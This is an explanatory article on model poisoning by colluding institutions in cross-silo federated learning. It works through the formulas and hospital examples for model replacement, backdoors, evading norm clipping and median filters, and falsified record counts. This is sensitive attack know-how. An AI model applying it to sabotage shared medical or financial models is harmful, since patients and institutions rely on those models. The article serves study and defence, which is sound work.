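# Model poisoning by colluding participants in cross-silo federated learning

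## What is cross-silo federated learning, and what is model poisoning by collusion?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold, without pooling the data. Each party trains the model on its own records and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. In cross-silo federated learning, the parties are institutions such as hospitals, banks or drug companies. There are usually between two and a hundred of them, and normally all take part in every round of training. Model poisoning means sending deliberately falsified changes to the server. It becomes collusion when several parties choose their false changes together, or when one attacker controls several parties and chooses for all of them.

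H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the term "federated learning" in 2016 for training across large numbers of unreliable devices such as phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) widened the definition to include small groups of organisations, and named the two settings "cross-device" and "cross-silo". Cross-silo learning appeals to institutions that cannot easily pool their data. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) calls medical records a classic example, because the total number of patients may be large, but their records are held in many separate health systems, and cost, privacy and regulation make them hard to pool. Banks that want to detect fraud across all their customers face a similar obstacle.

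### One round of training

A model is, for present purposes, a long list of numbers called parameters, which determine the output it gives for any input. The server holds the current list. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, divide a training round into four steps:

1. Each participant, or client, downloads the current model from the server.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data. It takes a number of small steps, and each step shifts the parameters in the direction that reduces the model's error on a batch of local records.
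3. Each client sends its update to the server. The update is the difference between the parameters the client ended with and the parameters it started from.
4. The server combines the updates by some formula, the aggregation rule, and applies the result to the model. The next round starts from there.

The standard aggregation rule is federated averaging. In words, the new model equals the old model plus a server step size times the weighted mean of the updates:

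$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \, \Delta_i$$

Here $w_t$ is the model at the start of round $t$, $n$ is the number of clients in the round, $\Delta_i$ is the update from client $i$, and $\eta$ is the server step size, which controls how far the model moves. The weights $p_i$ add up to one and are either equal or proportional to the number of records each client has. In the simplest version, which Avent and colleagues give for clients with equal amounts of data, the server averages the clients' finished models. This is the same formula with every $p_i$ equal to $1/n$ and $\eta$ equal to one.

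Suppose five hospitals, A to E, train a model to find tumours on scans, and each has a weight of one fifth. One of the model's parameters is currently 0.50. After local training, the hospitals send updates of +0.08, +0.10, +0.12, +0.09 and +0.11 for that parameter. The mean is +0.10, so with a step size of one the parameter moves to 0.60. The server does the same for every other parameter, often millions of them.

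Fred Hutch (2026), a cancer centre in Seattle, describes a real project that works in much the same way. Its model is meant to identify patients whose bone metastases (tumours that have spread to the bones) need early radiation. The centre's researchers choose a model structure using their own data, then send the model to partner centres. Each centre trains it on roughly 70% of its de-identified records and returns the parameters. A central location merges the results and sends the model out again. The remaining 30% of the records are for testing.

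The server has no access to patient records in any of these steps, so it cannot directly check that an update came from honest training on real data.

This description assumes that the clients hold the same kind of record about different people. Institutions can also hold different facts about the same people, as when a bank and a shop in one town share customers. In that case, the clients exchange intermediate results of the calculation instead of whole updates, and the averaging formula does not apply.

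### How institutions differ from devices

Most research on federated learning has focused on phones, and its conclusions do not carry over to a group of five hospitals. The comparison below follows Avent and colleagues, except for the row on data, which draws on Huang and colleagues and on *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality* (Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins, 2026).

| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
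|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 2 to 100 organisations | up to 10 billion devices |
| Clients in one round | normally all of them | a sample, typically 50 to 5,000 |
| Data per client | a large share of the whole | relatively little |
| Identity | the server can address each client by name | no client identifiers |
| Participation over time | every round | probably once at most |
| Availability | almost always online | a fraction at any moment, and 5% or more of a round's clients may drop out |

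The rows on numbers and participation matter most for an attacker. Someone who controls one phone among millions may never enter a training round, and if they do, their update is one of hundreds or thousands. An attacker inside a hospital federation is present in every round and can adjust the false updates as training goes on. Avent and colleagues judge that an adversary with a single client may be insignificant in the cross-device setting but could have an enormous effect in the cross-silo one.

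Clients in a cross-silo federation are also hard to replace. Stricker and colleagues, who study accidental failures such as crashes and broken connections, observe that the federation cannot simply substitute another client for a missing one, because there are few others and each may hold data that nobody else has. The same would be true if the partners expelled a hospital they suspected of cheating.

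However, the clients know one another. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects, from hospitals, banks, software platforms and research groups. All of them said that their projects ran under legal contracts, which cover matters such as the training procedure, the data each party must bring, access to the finished model, and penalties for violations. The sample is small, and some of the projects were still proofs of concept, but the unanimity is notable. A contract lets the other members retaliate after they discover a false update, but it doesn't keep that update out of the average. Kuo and colleagues also say that the contracts add no defence against an attack.

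The interviews also showed that every deployed federation relied on one trusted coordinator to handle contracts, monitoring and aggregation. A leading client usually has this role, though platform companies can share it. A dishonest coordinator could alter the model directly, without colluders. That is a separate problem, so the discussion of colluding clients assumes that the coordinator is honest.

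### How large real federations are

Several federations active in 2025 or 2026 are small even by cross-silo standards. The Cancer AI Alliance in the United States, for example, has four members (Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Johns Hopkins). According to Dana-Farber, their combined data covered more than a million patients when the alliance launched its training platform in 2025, and the alliance planned to add more centres. In March 2026 Fred Hutch reported that the four centres were testing the platform with eight pilot projects. Fred Hutch is also the alliance's coordinating centre, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Joins Cancer AI Alliance* (2024), so it is both a client and an organiser.

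Nine pharmaceutical companies train models of molecular structure together in the AI Structural Biology Network, according to Deutsche Telekom's company announcement *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026). The network runs on software from Apheris, a firm that operates federations for its customers. The announcement also mentions a 2025 feasibility study on automatically outlining multiple sclerosis lesions, in which three clinical institutions kept their brain scans, 512 cases in all, on site.

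The attacker share is $f/n$, where $f$ is the number of colluders in a round with $n$ clients. Two colluders would give an attacker share of one half in the Cancer AI Alliance and two ninths in the drug companies' network.

### Poisoning and collusion

If hospitals D and E in the example collude, $n$ is 5, $f$ is 2 and the attacker share is 40%. An attacker would need 2,000 phones to reach the same share of a cross-device round with 5,000 phones.

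Hospital D can corrupt the model in two ways. In data poisoning, it changes its data, for instance by relabelling scans with tumours as healthy, and then runs the agreed training procedure on the false records. In model poisoning, it leaves its data alone and sends whatever numbers it likes as its update. If D and E had each sent −0.15 for the parameter above, instead of +0.09 and +0.11, they would have cancelled the combined +0.30 from A, B and C, and the parameter would have stayed at 0.50.

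An attacker can do anything by model poisoning that they could do by data poisoning, since poisoned data affects the shared model only through the update. Avent and colleagues conjecture that the reverse is false, which would make model poisoning strictly stronger, but they knew of no formal proof. The two attacks also require different access. A technician who labels scans can poison data, while model poisoning requires control over the software that sends the update or over the connection to the server.

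Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy in general, so the tumour detector becomes unreliable for everyone, or training fails to converge on a useful model. A backdoor makes the model err only on inputs with a chosen feature and leaves its accuracy on other inputs unchanged. A common example in the literature is an image classifier that labels green cars as birds but gets all other cars right. In the hospital case, the detector might miss tumours only on scans with a small mark in one corner, and a routine accuracy test on unmarked scans would not reveal the problem. The difference between the two goals is one of degree, since a backdoor whose chosen feature appears in nearly every scan also lowers accuracy in general.

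Avent and colleagues distinguish collusion within one round from collusion across rounds, where earlier participants help later ones. In a cross-silo federation the same clients take part in every round, so hospitals D and E can do both. An intruder who has broken into the systems of both hospitals can also send both updates, without any agreement between the hospitals and perhaps without their staff knowing. The server receives the same numbers in either case, so "colluders" here covers clients under one attacker's control as well as willing partners.

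Researchers disagree about how likely poisoning is in cross-silo federated learning. Huang and colleagues regard it as a lesser problem in this setting, partly because organisations are harder to compromise than phones. This judgement is about likelihood, so it is compatible with the view that one bad client in a small federation could do great harm.

### What the colluders know

The server in federated learning sends the current model to every client, so the attackers, D and E, know all its parameters and the training procedure. They also have real patient data, which they can use to compute what an honest update would look like.

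If the server uses plain averaging, D and E can also work out the sum of the other participants' updates. After the honest round above, they see that the parameter moved from 0.50 to 0.60. The mean update was +0.10, so the five updates added up to +0.50. D and E subtract their own combined +0.20 and find that A, B and C together sent +0.30. They don't learn the three separate updates or what the three hospitals will send in the next round.

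Theoretical work often assumes a stronger opponent. In distributed computing, a Byzantine client is one that may send anything, whether through malice or a fault. An omniscient attacker also knows every honest update of the current round before choosing the false ones, so it can give the false updates a normal-looking size and spread. This is a worst-case assumption, because hospital A sends its update to the server and not to hospital D, and real colluders would ordinarily have to estimate A's update. The assumption is useful for testing defences, since a defence that holds against an omniscient attacker also holds against a less informed one with the same number of clients. But an attacker who has to guess may be unable to do the damage that one with full knowledge can.

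### Two conditions that make false updates harder to spot

Heterogeneity means that honest clients have different data and therefore send different updates. Hospitals serve populations that differ in age, region and illness. One oncologist whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed also pointed to small differences in procedure, such as how long technicians wait between injections of contrast dye before a CT scan. An unusual update may therefore come from an attacker or from an honest hospital with unusual patients.

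Secure aggregation uses cryptography to reveal only the sum of the updates to the server. Institutions have reason to want it because a single update can leak information about the records used to compute it. The server can still compute the mean, but it cannot examine hospital D's update separately. This makes most defences against poisoning harder to apply, including robust aggregation, a family of rules that replace the mean with formulas less sensitive to a few false updates.

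## How far can a few colluding institutions move an averaged model?

Under federated averaging, a client's weight determines how much its update counts, but nothing limits how large the update can be. A hospital with one fifth of the weight can multiply its update by five, and the mean will then contain the whole of the original update. Colluders can therefore choose the average, though they need larger updates if their share of the weight is small. When the server caps the size of each update, their share limits how far they can move the average.

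### Choosing the average

Suppose hospitals D and E want the mean update to equal some value $T$. Let $S$ be the sum of the honest updates, and let each of the $f$ colluders send the same update $b$. The mean of all $n$ updates is then $(S + fb)/n$. It equals $T$ when

$$b = \frac{nT - S}{f}$$

In the example round, A, B and C sent +0.08, +0.10 and +0.12, so $S$ is 0.30. If D and E want the parameter to fall by 0.20, each sends (5 × −0.20 − 0.30)/2, which is −0.65. The five updates add up to −1.00, their mean is −0.20, and the parameter moves from 0.50 to 0.30. D and E can repeat the calculation for every other parameter and so replace the shared model with one of their choice.

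The two updates don't have to be equal, as long as they add up to −1.30. D could send its honest +0.09 and E could send −1.39. An equal split keeps the larger of the two as small as possible, which helps the colluders if the server looks for unusually large updates.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates by any weighted sum in which every weight is non-zero, one Byzantine client can make the sum equal any vector it chooses. The server could give that client a weight of zero, but it would first have to know which client was Byzantine.

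The proof assumes that the attacker knows every honest update. Real colluders have to estimate $S$, and the mean then misses the target by the error in the estimate divided by $n$. If D and E expect the honest hospitals' updates to total 0.30 but the actual total is 0.24, the parameter falls by 0.212 instead of 0.20. A miss of this size hardly matters to an attacker who wants to ruin the model. A backdoor requires more precision, because the model must stay accurate on ordinary inputs.

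### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used this algebra to design an attack, which they called model replacement, that does not require the honest updates. The attacker trains a copy of the current shared model on a mixture of correctly labelled data and backdoor examples until it performs well on both. The attacker then subtracts the shared model from this copy, multiplies the difference by a large factor, and sends the result as an update. After averaging, the shared model is approximately the attacker's model.

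The attack relies on what happens late in training. By then the model fits the combined data about as well as it can, so hospital A's data may still pull a parameter up while B's and C's pull it down. The separate updates can be sizeable, but they roughly cancel. With $S$ close to zero, the formula reduces to

$$b \approx \frac{n}{f}\,T$$

The magnification is therefore $n/f$, the inverse of the attacker share. A single attacker among five hospitals has to send five times the change it wants, and two colluding hospitals each have to send 2.5 times that change. A single device in a round of a thousand has to send a thousand times the change. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, when several attackers took part in the same round, the attackers divided the update so that the parts added up to one backdoored model.

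The cancellation is less exact in a small federation, because it depends on honest updates from all five hospitals. If all five would have added up to zero, those from A, B and C add up to the negative of what D and E would have sent. D and E can correct for this difference when they begin the attack, because they can compute their honest updates from their own records.

With a server step size of $\eta$, the factor becomes $n/(\eta f)$. In the image experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, ten clients took part in each round and the server moved the model a tenth of the way towards the mean of their models. A lone attacker therefore needed a factor of 100 rather than 10. An attacker who doesn't know the right factor can raise it each round and test the shared model on the backdoor examples. Members of a cross-silo federation would normally know how many members there are.

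In these experiments, a single false update was enough to install the backdoor, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. The backdoor then faded as honest clients kept training. Some backdoors lasted longer than others, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected that the short-lived ones resembled the honest clients' data, so that ordinary training overwrote them.

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, tested a similar attack in a setting much closer to the cross-silo one. Ten clients with similar data trained a classifier of clothing images, and all ten took part in every round. One malicious client multiplied its updates by ten to make the model classify one particular sandal as a sneaker. Although this client did not try to estimate the other nine updates, after the third round the model gave the wrong answer with high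 confidence while still reaching good accuracy on the validation data.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues criticised this version because its effect on the model soon fades, so the attacker has to take part in every round. That is a serious drawback for an attacker who controls one phone among millions, but not for a hospital in a federation of five.

### Weights based on data size

If the weights depend on record counts, the colluders' combined weight $P$ replaces $f/n$ in the calculation. Near convergence, the required magnification is $1/P$, or $1/(\eta P)$ with a server step size of $\eta$. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) and *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) both use this form of the attack.

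A large institution can therefore do alone what would otherwise take several colluders. If hospital D holds 40% of all the scans, it needs a factor of only 2.5, the same as two colluders with equal weights. A small clinic with 2% of the scans would need a factor of 50. The attackers' influence in such a federation depends on their share of the weight rather than their number.

The server usually relies on each client to report how many records it has. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, observe that the server has neither the authority nor the means to check this number, because the data are private. They call misreporting it a "weight attack" and consider, among other cases, an attacker with far less data than the honest clients. Suppose that each of the five hospitals has 10,000 scans, but D and E each report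 30,000. The server then counts 90,000 scans and gives D and E two thirds of the weight, so the magnification they need falls from 2.5 to 1.5.

A client can also inflate its count without reporting a false number. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) point out in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that it can generate extra data or copy its data set. *Federated Learning* (2021), an overview of the field from a signal-processing perspective, treats false reporting as a distinctive problem because it lets a client corrupt both its own contribution and the rule the server uses to process it.

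Weighting all institutions equally removes the incentive to lie about dataset size. *FedSECA* (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2024), which proposes an aggregation rule for cross-silo federations, uses equal weights for this reason. But a clinic with 500 scans then counts as much as a hospital with 50,000, which makes poorer use of the data and gives a colluding clinic a full share of influence without lying. A wildly inflated dataset size would also stand out against the data that an institution's contract requires, though a moderate exaggeration might not.

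### Capping the size of each update

Model replacement depends on magnification, so an obvious countermeasure is to limit how long an update can be. The length, or norm, of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In norm clipping, the server sets a threshold $\tau$ and shrinks any longer update to length $\tau$ without changing its direction:

$$\Delta_i' = \Delta_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right)$$

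It then averages the results as before. Colluders can no longer choose the average, because they can contribute at most $f\tau/n$ to it. They reach this maximum when all their updates have length $\tau$ and point the same way. The table gives the limits for several cases, assuming equal weights and a server step size of one.

| Colluders | Attacker share | Magnification without clipping | Greatest contribution per round with clipping |
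|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital in five | 20% | 5 | 0.2τ |
| Two hospitals in five | 40% | 2.5 | 0.4τ |
| Two members in four, the size of the Cancer AI Alliance | 50% | 2 | 0.5τ |
| Two companies in nine | 22% | 4.5 | 0.22τ |
| One device in a thousand | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.001τ |

With clipping, D and E together have 400 times the influence of the single device. Clipping also makes false record counts more useful to them. If false counts give them two thirds of the weight, their limit rises from 0.4τ to 0.67τ.

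Sun and colleagues tested clipping on a model that recognises handwritten digits. Each round included thirty clients, one of them an attacker who knew the clipping threshold and kept its update just within it. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. A threshold of 3 largely stopped the backdoor and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy.

A threshold of 3 worked well in that test, but the result depends heavily on the attacker's share of the clients, which was one in thirty. The attacker could add at most 3/30, or 0.1, to the average in each round. If five hospitals used the same threshold and had updates of similar length, D and E could together add 0.4 × 3, or 1.2. The three honest hospitals, with updates of length 2, could also add at most 1.2, and only if all three updates pointed in exactly the same direction, so D and E could cancel the honest majority.

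A lower threshold does not solve this, because it also shortens the honest updates. Suppose $\tau$ is so low that the server clips all five updates to the same length. The two colluders contribute $0.4\tau$ in one direction. If the three honest hospitals have very different patients and their updates are at right angles to one another, their combined contribution has length $\sqrt{3} \times \tau/5$, or about $0.35\tau$, which is less than the colluders'. In a round of 1,000 clients with one attacker, the honest clients would contribute about $0.03\tau$ under the same assumptions, roughly thirty times the attacker's $0.001\tau$.

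Benjamin and colleagues raise a related objection to clipping in cross-silo federations. Clipping shrinks a false update but doesn't change its direction, and with few clients that direction can still dominate the average.

The server also has to know the norm of each update to enforce a limit on it. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so clients would have to prove cryptographically that their updates were within the limit. In 2019, Sun and colleagues described efficient proofs of this kind as an open research problem.

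### Small pushes over many rounds

Even with a limit on each round, the model's movement can add up over training. If D and E push in the same direction every round and nothing offsets their updates, the model moves by 0.4τ in one round, 4τ in ten and 20τ in fifty. With an attacker share of 0.1%, it moves by 0.05τ in fifty rounds.

Honest clients do usually push back. As the model moves away from its proper position, it makes more errors on their records, and their training steers it back. A simple calculation shows how far the colluders can get. Let $x$ be the distance the model has moved, and suppose that each honest client sends an update of length $cx$ in the opposite direction. The number $c$ is the fraction of the distance that honest training would recover in one round. Then

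$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{f}{n}\,\tau - \frac{n-f}{n}\,c\,x_t$$

The model stops moving when the two pushes balance, at a distance of

$$x^* = \frac{f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{\tau}{c}$$

If honest training recovers a tenth of the distance per round, D and E can move the model by about 3.1τ in ten rounds, and it eventually settles at 6.7τ. With an attacker share of 0.1%, it settles at only 0.01τ. These figures are only illustrative, because a real network does not respond this evenly in every direction. But they show why a persistent attack can remain harmless when the attackers are a tiny minority and may do harm when they are two hospitals in five.

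The formula also shows why backdoors are hard to correct. If no honest hospital has scans with the chosen mark in the corner, a model that misreads such scans makes no extra errors on honest records. The value of $c$ is therefore close to zero in that direction, and the push accumulates with almost no correction from honest updates.

Fung and colleagues tested an extreme case in which only one honest client had data that contradicted the attackers'. Ten honest clients each held images of a different digit, so only one had any 1s. Two attackers joined with images of 1s labelled as 7s and trained on them in the normal way, without magnifying their updates. They made up only a sixth of all clients but outnumbered the honest clients with 1s by two to one. The final model read 96% of the 1s as 7s.

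Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that accumulation is a problem for a wide range of aggregation rules. Their result covers any rule that treats each round's updates as anonymous and keeps no record of who sent what before, which includes plain averaging and averaging with a fixed clipping threshold. For some training problems, the model's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) stays above the best possible value by at least an amount proportional to

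$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

however long training goes on. Here $\sigma^2$ is the random variation in honest clients' calculations, and $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss rises as the model leaves its best position. The variation matters because it gives the colluders room. A false push that is no larger than the normal scatter does not stand out in any one round, though it adds up over many.

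The proof assumes omniscient attackers and requires at least four of them, with more needed as the number of rounds grows, so it does not strictly cover two colluders among the five hospitals. However, the mechanism behind the proof does not depend on having four attackers.

Small pushes add up only if they keep pointing the same way. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that earlier attacks often failed to do this. They measured how many entries of a false update changed sign from one round to the next, since an entry that raises a parameter in one round and lowers it in the next cancels its own effect. In one attack, more than 35% of the entries flipped in every round. In another, only about 10% flipped during most of the first thousand rounds, while the model's error rate was high. Later the proportion rose above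 40% and the model recovered.

PoisonedFL, Xie and colleagues' own attack, randomly assigns each parameter a plus or a minus at the start, and every false update in every later round has those signs. This direction need not relate to the task, because a large enough move in a random direction damages a trained model. The attackers therefore don't need to know the honest clients' data or updates. Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who adds fake phones to a large system, but two hospitals could agree on a list of signs just as easily.

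The same principle applies to centred clipping, in which the server limits each update's distance from a reference update rather than from zero. *Learning from History* proposed this rule, and *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) describes an attack on it. The false updates stay within the permitted distance but deviate in a consistent direction over time, to make the total deviation as large as possible.

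Evidence from cross-device systems supports the opposite conclusion, as the balance formula would suggest. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) ran a slow attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised. Under norm clipping, the attack reduced the model's accuracy by less than five percentage points.

### Presence in every round

An attacker who controls phones also has to wait for the server to select one. If 0.1% of devices are compromised and the server picks 50 at random, the probability that a round contains at least one attacker is

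$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 0.049$$

The attacker is present in about one round in twenty. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider even this too high for model poisoning, which requires control of the device's software. They suggest 0.01% of devices as a realistic upper limit, which would put an attacker in about one round in two hundred.

When a single compromised phone appears in a round, it is one of 50 clients, so it needs a magnification of 50 for model replacement and can contribute 0.02τ with clipping. Averaged over all rounds, the compromised phones, which make up 0.1% of devices, contribute only 0.001τ per round. Two or more of them appear in the same round only about once in 840 rounds, whereas Hospitals D and E are both present in all 840.

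Honest clients can repair the model in rounds when no attacker takes part. In most rounds, the balance formula's term for pushing the model away is zero, while the term for pulling it back remains. Sun and colleagues compared attackers who appeared at random with attackers who appeared at regular intervals, and found that the number of attackers mattered but the timing made little difference. The backdoor became much less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were compromised. In a federation of five equally weighted members, the smallest possible attacker share above zero is 20%.

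Sampling clients makes defense harder because the number of attackers varies from round to round. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) therefore sets a maximum number of Byzantine clients for the aggregation rule to tolerate in each sample. When the same five hospitals take part in every round, the number of attackers stays fixed, but the defender still does not know whether it is zero, one or two.

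Taking part in every round also gives colluders better information. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an attacker in a cross-device system sees the current model only when the server selects a compromised client. D and E see it every round, so under plain averaging they can calculate the honest total after each round and use it to improve their next estimate of $S$.

Colluding institutions can see whether their attack is working even if they do not know which aggregation rule the server uses. In PoisonedFL, the attackers test statistically whether the model has been moving in their chosen direction. If it has not, they assume that the server is filtering out their updates and make the next ones smaller.

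## What does collusion add to what separate attackers could do?

Two attackers in a federation of five make up 40% of the participants whether or not they know about each other. Collusion doesn't change that share, but it lets them use it more effectively.

Under norm clipping, hospitals D and E can each contribute at most 0.2τ to the average, so together they can contribute up to 0.4τ if they push in the same direction. If each picks a direction at random, the two directions will be almost at right angles, because a model has so many parameters, and the combined push will be only √2 × 0.2τ, or about 0.28τ. In general, $f$ coordinated pushes add up to $f$ times a single push, while $f$ random ones add up to about $\sqrt{f}$ times. Coordination therefore multiplies the combined push by about $\sqrt{f}$, which is 1.4 for two attackers and 4.5 for twenty.

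Real attackers would not choose their false updates at random, and some would push the model in the same direction without any contact. If D and E each wanted to ruin the model and reversed their honest updates, their false updates would be about as similar to each other as their honest ones. One published attack, XFED, needs no coordination between the malicious clients. But two hospitals that separately tried to install different backdoors would give each other little help.

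Unlike attackers who only push the model in the same direction, colluders can also compare their honest updates, make their false updates look normal beside each other, split a suspicious change between them, and agree on a plan for all of training.

### Pooling honest updates

A false update has to resemble the honest ones to pass a filter, so the attackers need to know roughly where the honest updates lie and how much they differ. Each colluder can run the agreed training procedure on its real records, and the group can compare the results before anyone sends an update to the server. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (2022) describes a well-known attack in which the colluders communicate to jointly estimate the mean and standard deviation for every parameter.

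A lone attacker has only one honest update per round. This gives a rough idea of the mean but no idea of the spread between institutions. Suppose that the honest updates for one parameter vary around a common value with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $f$ colluders use the mean of their own honest updates to guess the mean of the other $n-f$, their typical error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{f}+\frac{1}{n-f}}$$

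The error is 1.12σ for one hospital in five, 0.91σ for two in five, and 0.29σ for 20 clients in 50. Pooling therefore helps D and E much less than it helps a larger group with the same share of attackers.

Their estimate of the spread is also weak. In the example round, D and E would honestly have sent +0.09 and +0.11. The mean, 0.10, happens to be exactly right, but the standard deviation is 0.014, compared with 0.020 for A, B and C. Under plain averaging, they can work out the honest totals, but they can't get the spread from those either.

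### A small shift in every parameter

Early robust aggregation rules relied on the assumption that a harmful update must lie far from the honest ones. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that colluders can do serious damage by moving every parameter a short distance. Their colluders estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each parameter's honest updates, and all send the same false value:

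$$b_j = \mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

The attack works equally well whether the false value lies above or below the mean. The distance from the mean is $z$ standard deviations, and the colluders want $z$ to be as large as possible without the server rejecting the value.

To find this limit, Baruch and colleagues considered rules based on the median. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately, and a trimmed mean discards the most extreme values and averages the rest. The colluders can move the median to their own value if more than half of all clients are at that value or beyond it. They make up $f$ of the clients themselves, so they need

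$$s = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{2}+1 \right\rfloor - f$$

honest clients whose updates happen to lie further out in the same direction. (The brackets mean rounding down.) If honest updates follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the limit on $z$ comes from

$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n-f-s}{n-f}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of the curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above the mean.

With 20 colluders among 50 clients, a majority is 26, so the colluders need six of the 30 honest clients. A fifth of a bell curve lies more than 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so $z$ is 0.84. With two colluders among five hospitals, a majority is three, so D and E need one of the three honest hospitals. A third of the curve lies more than 0.43 standard deviations above the mean, so $z$ is 0.43. The attacker share is 40% in both cases, but $z$ is lower for the five hospitals because a majority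 must consist of whole clients, and each client is a larger share of a small federation.

Published versions of the formula differ. The preprint of February 2019 uses $(n-s)/n$, which treats the colluders' values as part of the bell curve. In the published reviews of the conference version (NeurIPS, 2019), one reviewer suggested the form with $n-f$ instead. *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024) also uses that form to describe the attack. The $n-f$ form is more consistent, because only honest updates follow the curve. The table shows how much the choice matters.

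| Clients | Colluders | Honest clients needed | z | z in the preprint's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 20 | 6 | 0.84 | 1.17 |
| 50 | 24 | 2 | 1.43 | 1.75 |

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) gives slightly different limits (0.3 for four colluders in ten and about 1.5 for 24 in 50), but the pattern is the same.

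The first row shows how much this attack depends on collusion. A lone attacker among five hospitals needs two of the four honest hospitals to have values beyond its own. On average, two of the four are above the mean, so the attacker's value has to stay at the mean. The same is true of a lone attacker in any federation with an odd number of members.

In the example, suppose D and E want to lower the parameter and the server uses the median. They estimate a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.014, so each sends 0.10 − 0.43 × 0.014, or about +0.094. The five updates in order are 0.08, 0.094, 0.094, 0.10 and 0.12, so the median is 0.094, down from 0.10 in the honest round. This shift of 0.006 is tiny compared with the updates of −0.65 that D and E needed to control a plain average, but they can make it to every parameter and repeat it in every round.

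The calculation uses an expected number of honest clients, so it doesn't guarantee success for every parameter. The probability that at least one of three honest hospitals has an update beyond 0.43 standard deviations is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. If none does, the median is the honest update closest to the colluders' value, so it still moves toward that value.

Having few clients therefore does not increase $z$. However, the shift is $z\sigma$, and $\sigma$ can be large when institutions have very different patients or customers. If A, B and C sent −0.10, +0.10 and +0.30, their standard deviation would be 0.20 instead of 0.02, and the same $z$ would allow a shift of 0.086 instead of 0.0086. If colluders made up 40% of clients, a federation of five would need about twice the spread of a federation of 50 to allow the same shift. The conference abstract of *A Little Is Enough* describes high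 variance between clients as what makes the attack possible. Large differences between hospitals would also make it harder for D and E to estimate the mean and spread from their own two updates.

### What the 2019 experiments showed

Baruch and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). They divided each data set among 51 clients. To measure the harm from a small shift, they first applied it to all the clients, with no defence. A shift of half a standard deviation reduced accuracy on the photographs from 59.6% to 28.4%. The digits were easier to learn, and accuracy on them fell only from 96.1% to 89.0%.

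In the next test, on the photographs, about a fifth of the clients colluded, using a shift of one standard deviation. Relative to its level without an attack, accuracy fell by 45% with a trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan (a rule that combines a trimmed mean with Krum) and 66% with Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. Plain averaging did best, with a fall of 28%, because the honest updates diluted the shift. The robust rules discarded some honest updates and kept false ones.

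The attack could also install backdoors. With 12 colluders and a shift limited to 0.2 standard deviations, a mark in the corner of the image triggered the photograph classifier's backdoor 81% of the time under a trimmed mean and 95% of the time under Krum, but only 7% of the time under plain averaging.

These experiments did not test the formula closely. For 12 colluders among 51 clients, the formula gives a $z$ of 0.36, or 0.60 in the preprint's version, but the accuracy tests used 1.0 and 1.5. Baruch and colleagues justified 1.5 with an example in which 24 of 50 clients collude. Twelve values on one side can shift the median without any of them being the median, which helps to explain why the attack still worked. But the results do not show that a $z$ of 0.36 would have been enough.

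Baruch and colleagues presented the attack as needing only the colluders' data, provided the colluders are a representative portion of the clients. A NeurIPS reviewer asked what counts as representative and objected that the evaluation did not state whether the 12 attackers knew the honest updates. Both points matter more for two hospitals than for 12 clients with randomly divided data.

Benjamin and colleagues later used the attack to test their cross-silo aggregation rule. They found that the value of $z$ calculated from the number of clients was ineffective in that setting, so they set it by hand to 1 plus a margin, based on its effect on an undefended model. This fits the small values in the table. A larger $z$ does more harm if the server accepts the update, but makes the update easier to reject.

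### False updates that make each other look normal

Some aggregation rules judge each update by its distance from the nearest others. Suppose E attacks alone and sends +0.05 while D honestly sends +0.09. The closest update to E's is A's +0.08, which is 0.03 away. Every other hospital has a neighbour within 0.02, so E stands out. If D and E both send +0.05, their updates are identical, so the distance between them is zero. A, B and C are still 0.02 apart, so the false updates now look more typical than the honest ones.

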